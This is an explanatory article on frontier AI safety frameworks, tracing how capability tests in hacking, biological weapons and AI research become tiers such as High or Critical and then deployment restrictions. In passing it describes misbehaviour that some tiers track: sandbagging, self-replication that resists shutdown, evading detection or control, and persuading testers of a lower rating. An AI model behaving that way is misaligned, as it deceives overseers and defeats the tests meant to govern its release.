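# Mapping graded AI capability ratings to deployment restrictions

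## From a capability test to a limit on release

Companies that build the most capable AI models grade them for dangerous abilities before release. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or speed up AI research. They compare the results with written descriptions of ability, place the model in a tier with a name like High or Critical, and apply the safeguards and release limits attached to that tier. They set out the tiers and their consequences in a public document, usually called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the central mechanism an if-then commitment, meaning that if tests show a model can do a certain thing, the developer takes a step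 it chose in advance.

### The chain, followed through one model

The developer in this example, its model Wren and all numbers about Wren are invented. The developer sorts its models by hacking ability into Low, Medium, High and Critical. Each tier above Low has a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do to enter that tier. A model enters High if it can take over a reasonably well defended company network with almost no human help.

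Testers give Wren 40 hacking exercises in a sealed-off copy of an office network. To see the most Wren can do, they switch off its trained refusals, give it hacking software and allow ten attempts at each exercise. These steps are called elicitation, and they matter because a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe. Wren solves 26 of the 40 exercises.

Wren's score of 26 doesn't by itself determine its tier, because the capability threshold is defined in terms of a real company's network and the exercises only approximate one. The developer had therefore set a deliberately low alert threshold of 20 exercises, so that a model passing it gets closer study while there is still some distance, called the safety buffer, to the capability threshold. Wren has passed the alert threshold, so outside specialists spend two weeks testing it on a larger network. It gets most of the way in, with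 one hint. The specialists can neither confirm nor rule out that Wren has reached High, and the developer rates it High.

Real developers have done much the same. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. These developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

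The High tier requires four safeguards for Wren: training to refuse requests for help with attacks, software that monitors conversations for signs of hacking, identity checks on anyone who wants the full ability, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). Testers then try to get around the safeguards, and a committee decides on release only after they finish. It offers Wren to the public with hacking requests blocked. It gives an unblocked version to 30 security firms whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. The weights stay private. Each of these choices is a deployment restriction, a limit on who, if anyone, may use a model, for what purpose, and in what form.

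Real frameworks follow a similar order. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its survey *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* finds that developers typically apply two thresholds in sequence. The first is for capability, and a model that crosses it must then meet the second, a standard of acceptable risk with its safeguards in place.

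The first of these standards is much more binding than the second. An outsider with access to the model could, in principle, check it against a description of ability. For the second standard, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and the Forum adds that developers also weigh how well society could withstand misuse. The process starts with a count of solved exercises, but people inside the company make the final judgment, using a standard that has no numerical threshold.

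### What an ordinal scale leaves open

Low, Medium, High and Critical form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is another example. A mineral ranks above whatever it can scratch, so diamond is 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8. These minerals are each one rank apart, but laboratory measurements put diamond at roughly four times the hardness of corundum, and corundum at only about twice the hardness of topaz.

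Numbering the tiers from 1 to 4 adds no information beyond their order. The labels 1, 2, 30, 400 would record the same order, so the scale does not support any conclusion that changes when one set of labels replaces the other. This rules out averaging tiers across fields and claiming that the step from High to Critical is as large as the step from Medium to High.

The label also hides differences within a tier. Suppose Wren's successor solves 39 of the 40 exercises and the specialists place it just short of Critical. Both models are rated High, so the same list of safeguards applies to both. A rival model only slightly weaker than Wren is rated Medium and is exempt from those safeguards.

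The meaning of a tier also depends on the field and the company. A High rating in hacking cannot be compared with a High rating in biology because the two scales share no common unit. In the framework versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta does not release models rated High, OpenAI releases them with safeguards and security controls, and Microsoft requires further review and mitigation.

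### Capability, propensity and two kinds of risk

A capability tier grades what a model can do under specified conditions, whereas propensity is what the model tends to do. If Wren refuses 99 hacking requests out of 100, its propensity to help is low, but its capability is unchanged, and a user who finds a wording it accepts can still get its help. Conversely, a model that tries to break into every server it encounters but has little hacking skill has a worrying propensity and a Low tier.

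Propensity matters most where people fear the model's own conduct more than its misuse by someone else. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves room for it: in the passage that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces, signatories must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or estimates of risk. (METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.)

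Risk is a further step away from the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year against companies of a certain size, and that 1 in 100 succeeds. With Wren's full ability behind them, 3 in 100 would succeed, which makes 30 break-ins instead of 10. The 20 extra break-ins are Wren's inherent risk, the risk it would pose without safeguards. Now let the safeguards deny Wren's help in nine attempts out of ten. Only 100 attempts benefit from it, and the number of extra break-ins falls to 2. This is the residual risk. Wren is as good a hacker as before and its tier is still High, although the expected damage has dropped by nine tenths. (The sum leaves out any new criminals whom an easy tool might attract.)

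Developers have not always graded the same thing. OpenAI's first framework, as METR quotes it in the March 2025 edition of its survey, scored each model before and after mitigation on a scale from "low" to "critical". OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. The grade that governed release therefore measured the risk that remained after mitigation. In the second version, from April 2025, High describes the model's capability, and adequate safeguards are a separate condition. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability, provided it judges the safeguards good enough.

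People care about risk, but developers grade capability mainly because they can measure it before release. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI developers have no such history. Developers could instead set thresholds by the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, because small models can be harmful and large ones harmless. The Forum presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise between the two and reports that they are the most common type, but concedes that they are an indirect proxy for risk and can miss how people use a system after release.

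### Forms of release

"Release" covers several quite different acts, and they differ most in whether the developer can undo them.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes, by switching the model off |
| A few testers | Outside evaluators whom the developer has invited | Yes, by closing their access |
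| Vetted users | People or firms whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Yes, one account at a time if need be |
| Public interface | Anyone who signs up, through an app or through an API (a channel for requests from other software) | Yes for the model, no for the answers it has already given |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who obtains the file | No |

Bengio and colleagues divide the range more finely, into seven levels. They distinguish letting outside users train a model further through the interface, as some developers do, from letting them only converse with it. This matters for safety because further training gives users more power over the model's behaviour. A developer can also move down the table in stages, giving more people access as problems come to light, which works as long as each step can be reversed.

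The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's periodic assessment of AI companies, reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release. The order was feasible because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the public had been able to download the weights, Anthropic could not have shut off access to the model. Websites that host models can delete the file, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved earlier.

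Making the weights downloadable also removes many of the safeguards, because a user who has the file can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored. For Wren, this would raise the residual risk from 2 extra break-ins back towards the full 20. Theft has the same effect, so even a model used only internally can end up in the last row of the table. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include measures to secure the weights.

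### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. By the following autumn, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed only two more, from Google DeepMind and from Magic, a small company that builds coding models.

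The push for wider adoption came from a summit of governments and companies in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers promised there to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They committed to naming the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). The promise was voluntary, but California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework.

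In December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies that had made the Seoul commitments had published no such framework, and IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different sort. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine leading companies, using evidence up to June 2026, and found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full framework.

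Nine of METR's twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting deployment, but only eight companies' frameworks contain both. xAI is one of the eight, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure there that connects a crossed threshold with a decision about release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on their risk management and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

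Clearer wording would remove some of that vagueness, but it would not settle whether a capability rating is the right basis for restricting release. That depends partly on whether the tier provides enough information to choose the restriction. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from hacking by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success, then adjusting the result for the form of release. A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance of success. The other factors must come from other sources, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values for the form of release as illustrative assumptions.

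The other question is whether a High rating gives the developer sufficient reason to withhold Wren, and from whom. Wren may well deserve the rating, and the developer may know exactly how much damage it could do. But if criminals can already download an equally good model, the marginal risk, meaning the risk that Wren's release adds to what exists, may be small. Blocking hacking requests would still take a useful tool away from the people who repair networks.

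## How capability tiers are defined

To set a capability threshold, a developer identifies a harm serious enough to justify special rules, traces the ways a model could cause it, and works out the minimum capabilities the model would need for one of those ways to succeed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows this procedure most clearly. It calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and each is meant to be the minimal set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

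### From a severe harm to a threshold

The developer first has to decide what counts as severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google DeepMind gives no figure. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) finds no number that all developers share, and itself refers to tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

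Tracing the paths from a model's abilities to a disaster is called threat modelling, a method developers borrowed from computer and national security. Analysts can start from the disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and look for points where a model would help the attacker. They can also start from something a model does well and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. The result is a scenario that specifies the attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, the model abilities that would help and the other tools required.

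OpenAI's tests for biology follow such a scenario. They divide making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker who fails at any stage has no usable weapon. To make the attack possible, the model only has to supply what this attacker lacks at the stages where they would otherwise fail, which doesn't require being good at biology in general. The threshold should describe that much help and no more.

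When there are several paths to harm, a model can meet the threshold through any one of them. A model reaches OpenAI's High tier for hacking if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. However, a path that the analysts never thought of gets no threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the method depends on people being able to list the dangers in advance, and he expects them to be unable to do so for a system more intelligent than they are.

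### Actor, task, baseline and severity

A model reaches OpenAI's High tier for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Assistance is counterfactual if the novices would not otherwise have had it, and OpenAI's baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold therefore depends on an actor (the novice), a task (creating a known threat), a baseline (the tools of 2021) and a level of severity (the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm).

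OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. If the threshold covered people with no background, a model would also have to teach them basic laboratory skills, so only a more capable model would qualify. If it covered only experts, even an excellent model could fall short, because an expert may need little help with a known agent.

The wording of the task also affects how high the threshold is. "Known" keeps it low because the model can draw on what others have already worked out. "Create" also keeps it low because it doesn't require a successful attack, which would take help with more stages.

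A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Three groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Five people succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 with AI models that are already public, and 24 with the new model. The new model's uplift is 19 people in 100 when measured against the 2021 tools, but 4 in 100 when measured against the public models. A developer could reasonably call the first figure meaningful and the second not.

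A baseline that moves with the market allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 4 successes per 100 attempts to the previous level, no single release looks serious, but together they add 20. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a developer may then have to treat its model as dangerous even when anyone can already download an equally good one, while less careful competitors carry on.

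Developers use different baselines. Google DeepMind measures uplift in misuse against a world without generative AI. When the Forum compared policies in mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, whereas Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with the tools available at the time. OpenAI doesn't use the same baseline year throughout. For AI research, it measures against its own researchers' output in 2024, and Mowshowitz points out that with a 2021 baseline, the models of early 2025 would already have been very close to High.

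Google DeepMind provides the clearest example of tiers that differ only in the severity of harm. In April 2026 it added a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Tracked and Critical levels cover the same actors (people with low to medium resources) and the same reference scenarios. The Critical level requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", while the Tracked level requires a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

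OpenAI has a second scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This scale covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the bar in the *Preparedness Framework*. Causing a smaller harm takes less capability, so a threshold derived from it should be lower. Yet the middle tier for biology repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold nearly word for word, and the top tier repeats its Critical threshold. Either the thresholds depend less on the size of the harm than the method implies, or the wording is too coarse to reflect the difference.

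### From High to Critical in biology

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology changes both the actor and the task, and a model can again meet it in either of two ways. A model meets it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It also meets it if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can carry out every step of making a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved.

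OpenAI's High and Critical tiers differ in kind. It defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical ones as those that present a new route "with no ready precedent". At High, it foresees more frequent attacks with known biological or chemical agents, and at Critical, possibly millions of deaths. The two definitions share no common measure, so nobody could say how close a High model is to Critical.

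The definitions allow a model to meet the Critical threshold without meeting the High one. For example, a specialised design tool might help an expert invent a new agent but be useless to a novice who can't interpret its output. General-purpose chatbots will probably reach High before Critical.

A rating in this category also covers both biological and chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage. It uses those tests as indicators for chemical weapons too, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could look safer than it is.

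### The scales side by side

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The last three rows show OpenAI's second scale.

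| Scale and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | AI research and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a threat with no human | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
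| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Gives low to medium resourced actors help that creates a material risk of significant harm | No level | Is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Gives the same actors help that adds expected harm at severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; at a second, higher level, can replace any Google team that improves AI |
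| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | As High | As High, for small organisations | Does sustained work at about expert level and reliably evades detection |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | As Critical | As Critical | Outdoes the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it evades control |

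Google DeepMind's column for weapons also takes in nuclear and radiological ones.

OpenAI mostly defines its tiers by what a model can do, such as automating an attack from beginning to end. For weapons and hacking, Google DeepMind describes a consequence, additional expected harm, even though it derives its levels as sets of capabilities. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well the targets can defend themselves, so an unchanged model could in principle cross Google DeepMind's line if either of these changed.

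In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic finds OpenAI's High threshold for hacking vague and objects that it depends on automation. An AI model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them, which would be frightening but would not clearly count as High. Google's wording covers that case because any large enough uplift qualifies, whether or not a human is still involved.

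Some AI research thresholds are defined by how a model has been used and what resulted, rather than by its ability. A model reaches Google's first Critical level in this area only if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated. A model never used for research couldn't meet that description, however good at research it might be.

### Levels removed and levels added

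OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI explains in its change log that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its work. Under the old rules, a model rated Low or Medium could be deployed, so a move between those two levels didn't require the company to do anything differently. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

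Mowshowitz concedes most of this. He writes that every model OpenAI would build is at least Low, that every decent one is by now at least Medium, and that everyone had agreed Medium models could be released. He still misses the lower levels because they helped people think. He had used the levels as a scale from 0.0 (no danger at all) to 4.0 (a model one should stop training). They also let him ask how dangerous Medium was and what might change that.

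The decimals are too precise for an ordinal scale, but his complaint doesn't depend on them. With four levels, an outsider could see a model move from Low to Medium and know that the company had noticed, whereas with two, every model below High gets the same rating. OpenAI promises to publish its test results in each field for major releases, so an outsider can still follow the scores, but without the company's own judgment of what they mean.

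Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a lower tier in April 2026, placing Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels. It had sharpened the Critical levels in September 2025 to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated when it added the new tier, explains that the company wants to identify and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. So far, there are Tracked levels for weapons and loss of control, but not for hacking or manipulation.

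A model at a Tracked level can already do significant damage. Before releasing it, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not need the full safety case (a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough) that a Critical level calls for. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level. Unlike a Tracked level, this threshold only gives early warning and has no associated harm of its own.

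OpenAI's removal of levels and Google's addition of them both fit the rule that a level belongs on the scale if reaching it changes what the developer must do. The levels OpenAI removed had triggered no action, while the ones Google added do. Mowshowitz objects to the rule itself, because a level can also be useful to people outside the company who only want to know how capable a model is. OpenAI's second scale, the one for regulators, has a bottom tier again.

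### Fields left off the scale

Before a developer can define tiers, it has to choose which capability areas will have them. OpenAI uses five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and tests must be able to track it. The harm must be severe, "net new" (not possible with existing tools, such as those available in 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks that suit such frameworks, and they correspond closely to four of OpenAI's five criteria. The Forum's list omits the fifth, measurability, which is the criterion least connected with danger because a threat can be just as serious when nobody knows how to test for it.

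OpenAI classes some fields that do not meet its criteria as Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level. These include sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than it could, and autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, find resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI says it will study these fields and may promote them. Mowshowitz would define High and Critical levels for them now, even if OpenAI could only judge them by impression, and would treat a suspected High as a High.

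OpenAI lists nuclear weapons as a research category for a different reason. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI says it cannot fully study the field outside a classified setting. It adds that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment. Google DeepMind puts nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the same level.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether in 2025. The 2023 version rated a model Critical in that category if it could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that many of the problems persuasion poses need solutions at the level of society, and that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria. This is largely because the framework defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election may not cause any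 of these.

Mowshowitz thinks the obstacle is the last criterion, that harm be immediate or irremediable, and that OpenAI has applied it wrongly. Even if harm from persuasion comes slowly and is reversible in theory, the people who would have to reverse it are the ones the model has persuaded, and they may no longer want to. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince its testers that it was below that level. His argument is strongest for models that persuasive. For ordinary political messaging, where opponents can answer and voters can change their minds, OpenAI's view that society has to provide much of the remedy is more convincing.

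Google DeepMind added persuasion to its scale, under the name "harmful manipulation", five months after OpenAI had dropped it. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory. It argues against the most expensive protection for the model's weights because the harm would come more slowly than in other fields and society could defend itself. OpenAI used similar reasoning to justify having no level for persuasion.

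A risk area without capability tiers still has rules, but test results in that area no longer determine whether a model can be released. For example, OpenAI forbids the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns, but its 2025 rules removed the 2023 provision that let a high enough persuasion score block a model. In the legal framework, OpenAI names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but defines no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

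### Words that no test can settle

A capability threshold has to separate models that meet it from models that don't, and much of the current wording is too vague to do this. OpenAI's thresholds require "meaningful" assistance to novices and "reasonably hardened" targets for hacking. Google's require "sufficient" uplift, "material" risk and beliefs that change "substantially". None of these terms comes with a number or a procedure for finding one.

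OpenAI doesn't say whether "meaningful" refers to a ratio, a difference or a number of lives. In the invented trial, the new model raised the novices' success from 5 in 100 to 24 in 100. Suppose a second model raises success on a harder task from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Both multiply success by about five, but the first adds 19 successes per 100 people and the second adds fewer than one. If the harder task produced a far deadlier weapon, the second model might still add more expected deaths. A tester could therefore call either result meaningful.

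Developers can define thresholds more exactly. One part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. Anyone with the company's records could check this, but only afterwards. Mowshowitz calculates that the company would have gone through about three generations of models before it could be sure it had crossed the threshold, and more if each generation helped to build the next. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which might give earlier warning but is again a matter of judgment.

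Even a fairly detailed threshold can become looser when the company that wrote it restates it. Half of OpenAI's formal Critical threshold for hacking requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. When OpenAI first gave a model that rating, its *Path to Astra* described the rating as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. A short public explanation has to leave things out, but a model might fit this one without exploiting flaws of every severity or attacking any critical system.

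### Why the tiers cannot be equated

OpenAI's High tier can't be matched to a Critical level at Google DeepMind because both companies define their tiers in vague terms. The biology definitions look similar, since both describe help for fairly weak attackers, measured against roughly the same past baseline. But OpenAI defines these attackers by skill and Google defines them by resources, so a wealthy group with no scientists meets only OpenAI's definition, and a poor graduate student in microbiology meets only Google's. OpenAI also has a biological tier above High, while Google has none above its first Critical level.

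OpenAI and Google define their capability thresholds for AI research relative to their own staff. OpenAI considers how much a model helps its researchers compared with 2024. Google's highest level is a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The same model could therefore reach the threshold at one company and miss it at the other because the second company's researchers are better or cost less.

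Developers sometimes use the same tier names to grade different things. According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 description of its framework, Meta sorted models into Moderate, High and Critical by the risk they posed in a proposed form of release. The same model could therefore rank lower behind a closed interface than as a downloadable file. OpenAI's High rating, by contrast, is based on the model's capability and doesn't change with the form of release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed a starting point for safety standards that developers would share.

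## How test results are turned into a tier

Developers usually start with automated tests, which are easy to repeat, then study how much people achieve with the model's help, and then ask specialists for their judgment. Test scores largely determine the early assessment, but they have very little influence by the time a committee or a group of senior staff reads all the evidence and decides the model's tier.

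Anthropic, for example, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them, with a serious possibility of catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

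Anthropic reached the CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The finding therefore depends on how Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.1.

### Automated tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes five automated tests. Each has a mark above which Anthropic calls the result notable.

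| Test | Threshold it bears on | Mark for a notable result | Result of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | More than 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order | CB-1 | All five criteria for all 10 viruses, by at least one method | All five criteria for 1 of 10 |
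| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three quarters of 57 human participants; a higher mark is the best participant | Passed the lower mark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

Mythos 5.1 passed two of the three CB-1 tests. Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may" cross the CB-1 threshold, because the threshold concerns what people could do with the model's help, while the tests measure what the model can do alone on a computer. Anthropic also doubts the test that Mythos 5.1 failed, because the automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not. The company plans to stop using it.

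The model also passed at least the lower mark on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic still placed it below CB-2. It calls these tests "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, meaning that a model that could replace a top specialist should pass them, but so might many models that could not. A low score would have counted strongly against CB-2, but since the model scored high, people had to judge whether it belonged in that tier.

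### Tests with people and expert ratings

Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not, but one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 compared specialists with generalists. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

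CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, so this result supports the higher rating. The support is weak, because a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not one of a handful of world-leading experts, and nobody carried out the teams' plans. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped. The only evidence on that came from the participants. Of the nine who gave an opinion, seven thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

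Anthropic then asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, no better than textbooks and a simple web search. Nobody gave a 4, the rating for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The three chemists' ratings differed so widely that the results seem to depend heavily on who is asking the questions.

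The reviewers' descriptions mattered more than their ratings. The reviewers reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, kept returning to the same design, accepted a user's framing when a good adviser would have challenged it, and presented guesses as reliable figures. Anthropic judged that a model with these faults could not replace a top specialist. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the published evidence, notes that most of the CB-2 finding depends on such failures. The failures are relevant because a team would hire a top specialist for original ideas and good judgment, but Anthropic has no score that marks how much better the model's ideas would have to become.

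### The finding

People must judge whether these scores, ratings and descriptions show that a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the evidence and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

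Anthropic words its two findings differently. For CB-1, it says that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it did. For CB-2, it concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short. Three months earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the same CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

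Opus 5.5 is thus below CB-2 partly because it resembles Mythos 5.1, which is below CB-2 partly because it resembles Mythos 5, which was a difficult case. Each comparison is reasonable, but risk can creep up over a series of them, as it can when the baseline moves with every release. Anthropic also tests each model, but its automated tests do not decide whether a model reaches CB-2, and it says it may omit expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

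Outside testing can reduce the doubt, though it may not address the threshold directly. METR (2026) examined the effect of Opus 5.5 on AI research, using five tasks and ten business days of access. It stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic accurately reports that external testing produced findings consistent with its own determination that the model is far from replacing its researchers, but this is a weaker claim than saying the testing confirmed that determination.

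### Why an inability is harder to show

One clear success proves that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused or deliberately underperformed, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

Anthropic's CB-2 finding is sound if attackers would get no more out of Mythos 5.1 than the company's specialists did, but the tests leave some doubt about that. Most of the expert sessions used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it considered disqualifying were somewhat worse there than in the finished model. It found similar weaknesses in the finished model too, and says the earlier version's problems only modestly lower its confidence. Better prompts and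 tools also removed some of the faults, but not the lack of original ideas.

Google DeepMind says its tests have to allow for the possibility that other people will put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than its own staff and may use its own rate of progress as evidence of what the model can do.

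A test can also be too easy. Once models score near the maximum, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model that is just good enough from one that is far better. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it has redacted from its public risk report.

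Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic is "going on vibes" here and shows no sign of fixing it. But the threshold concerns whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, and months of real research are closer to that than any short test. However, outsiders can't check the impressions of Anthropic's staff, who also have an interest in releasing the model.

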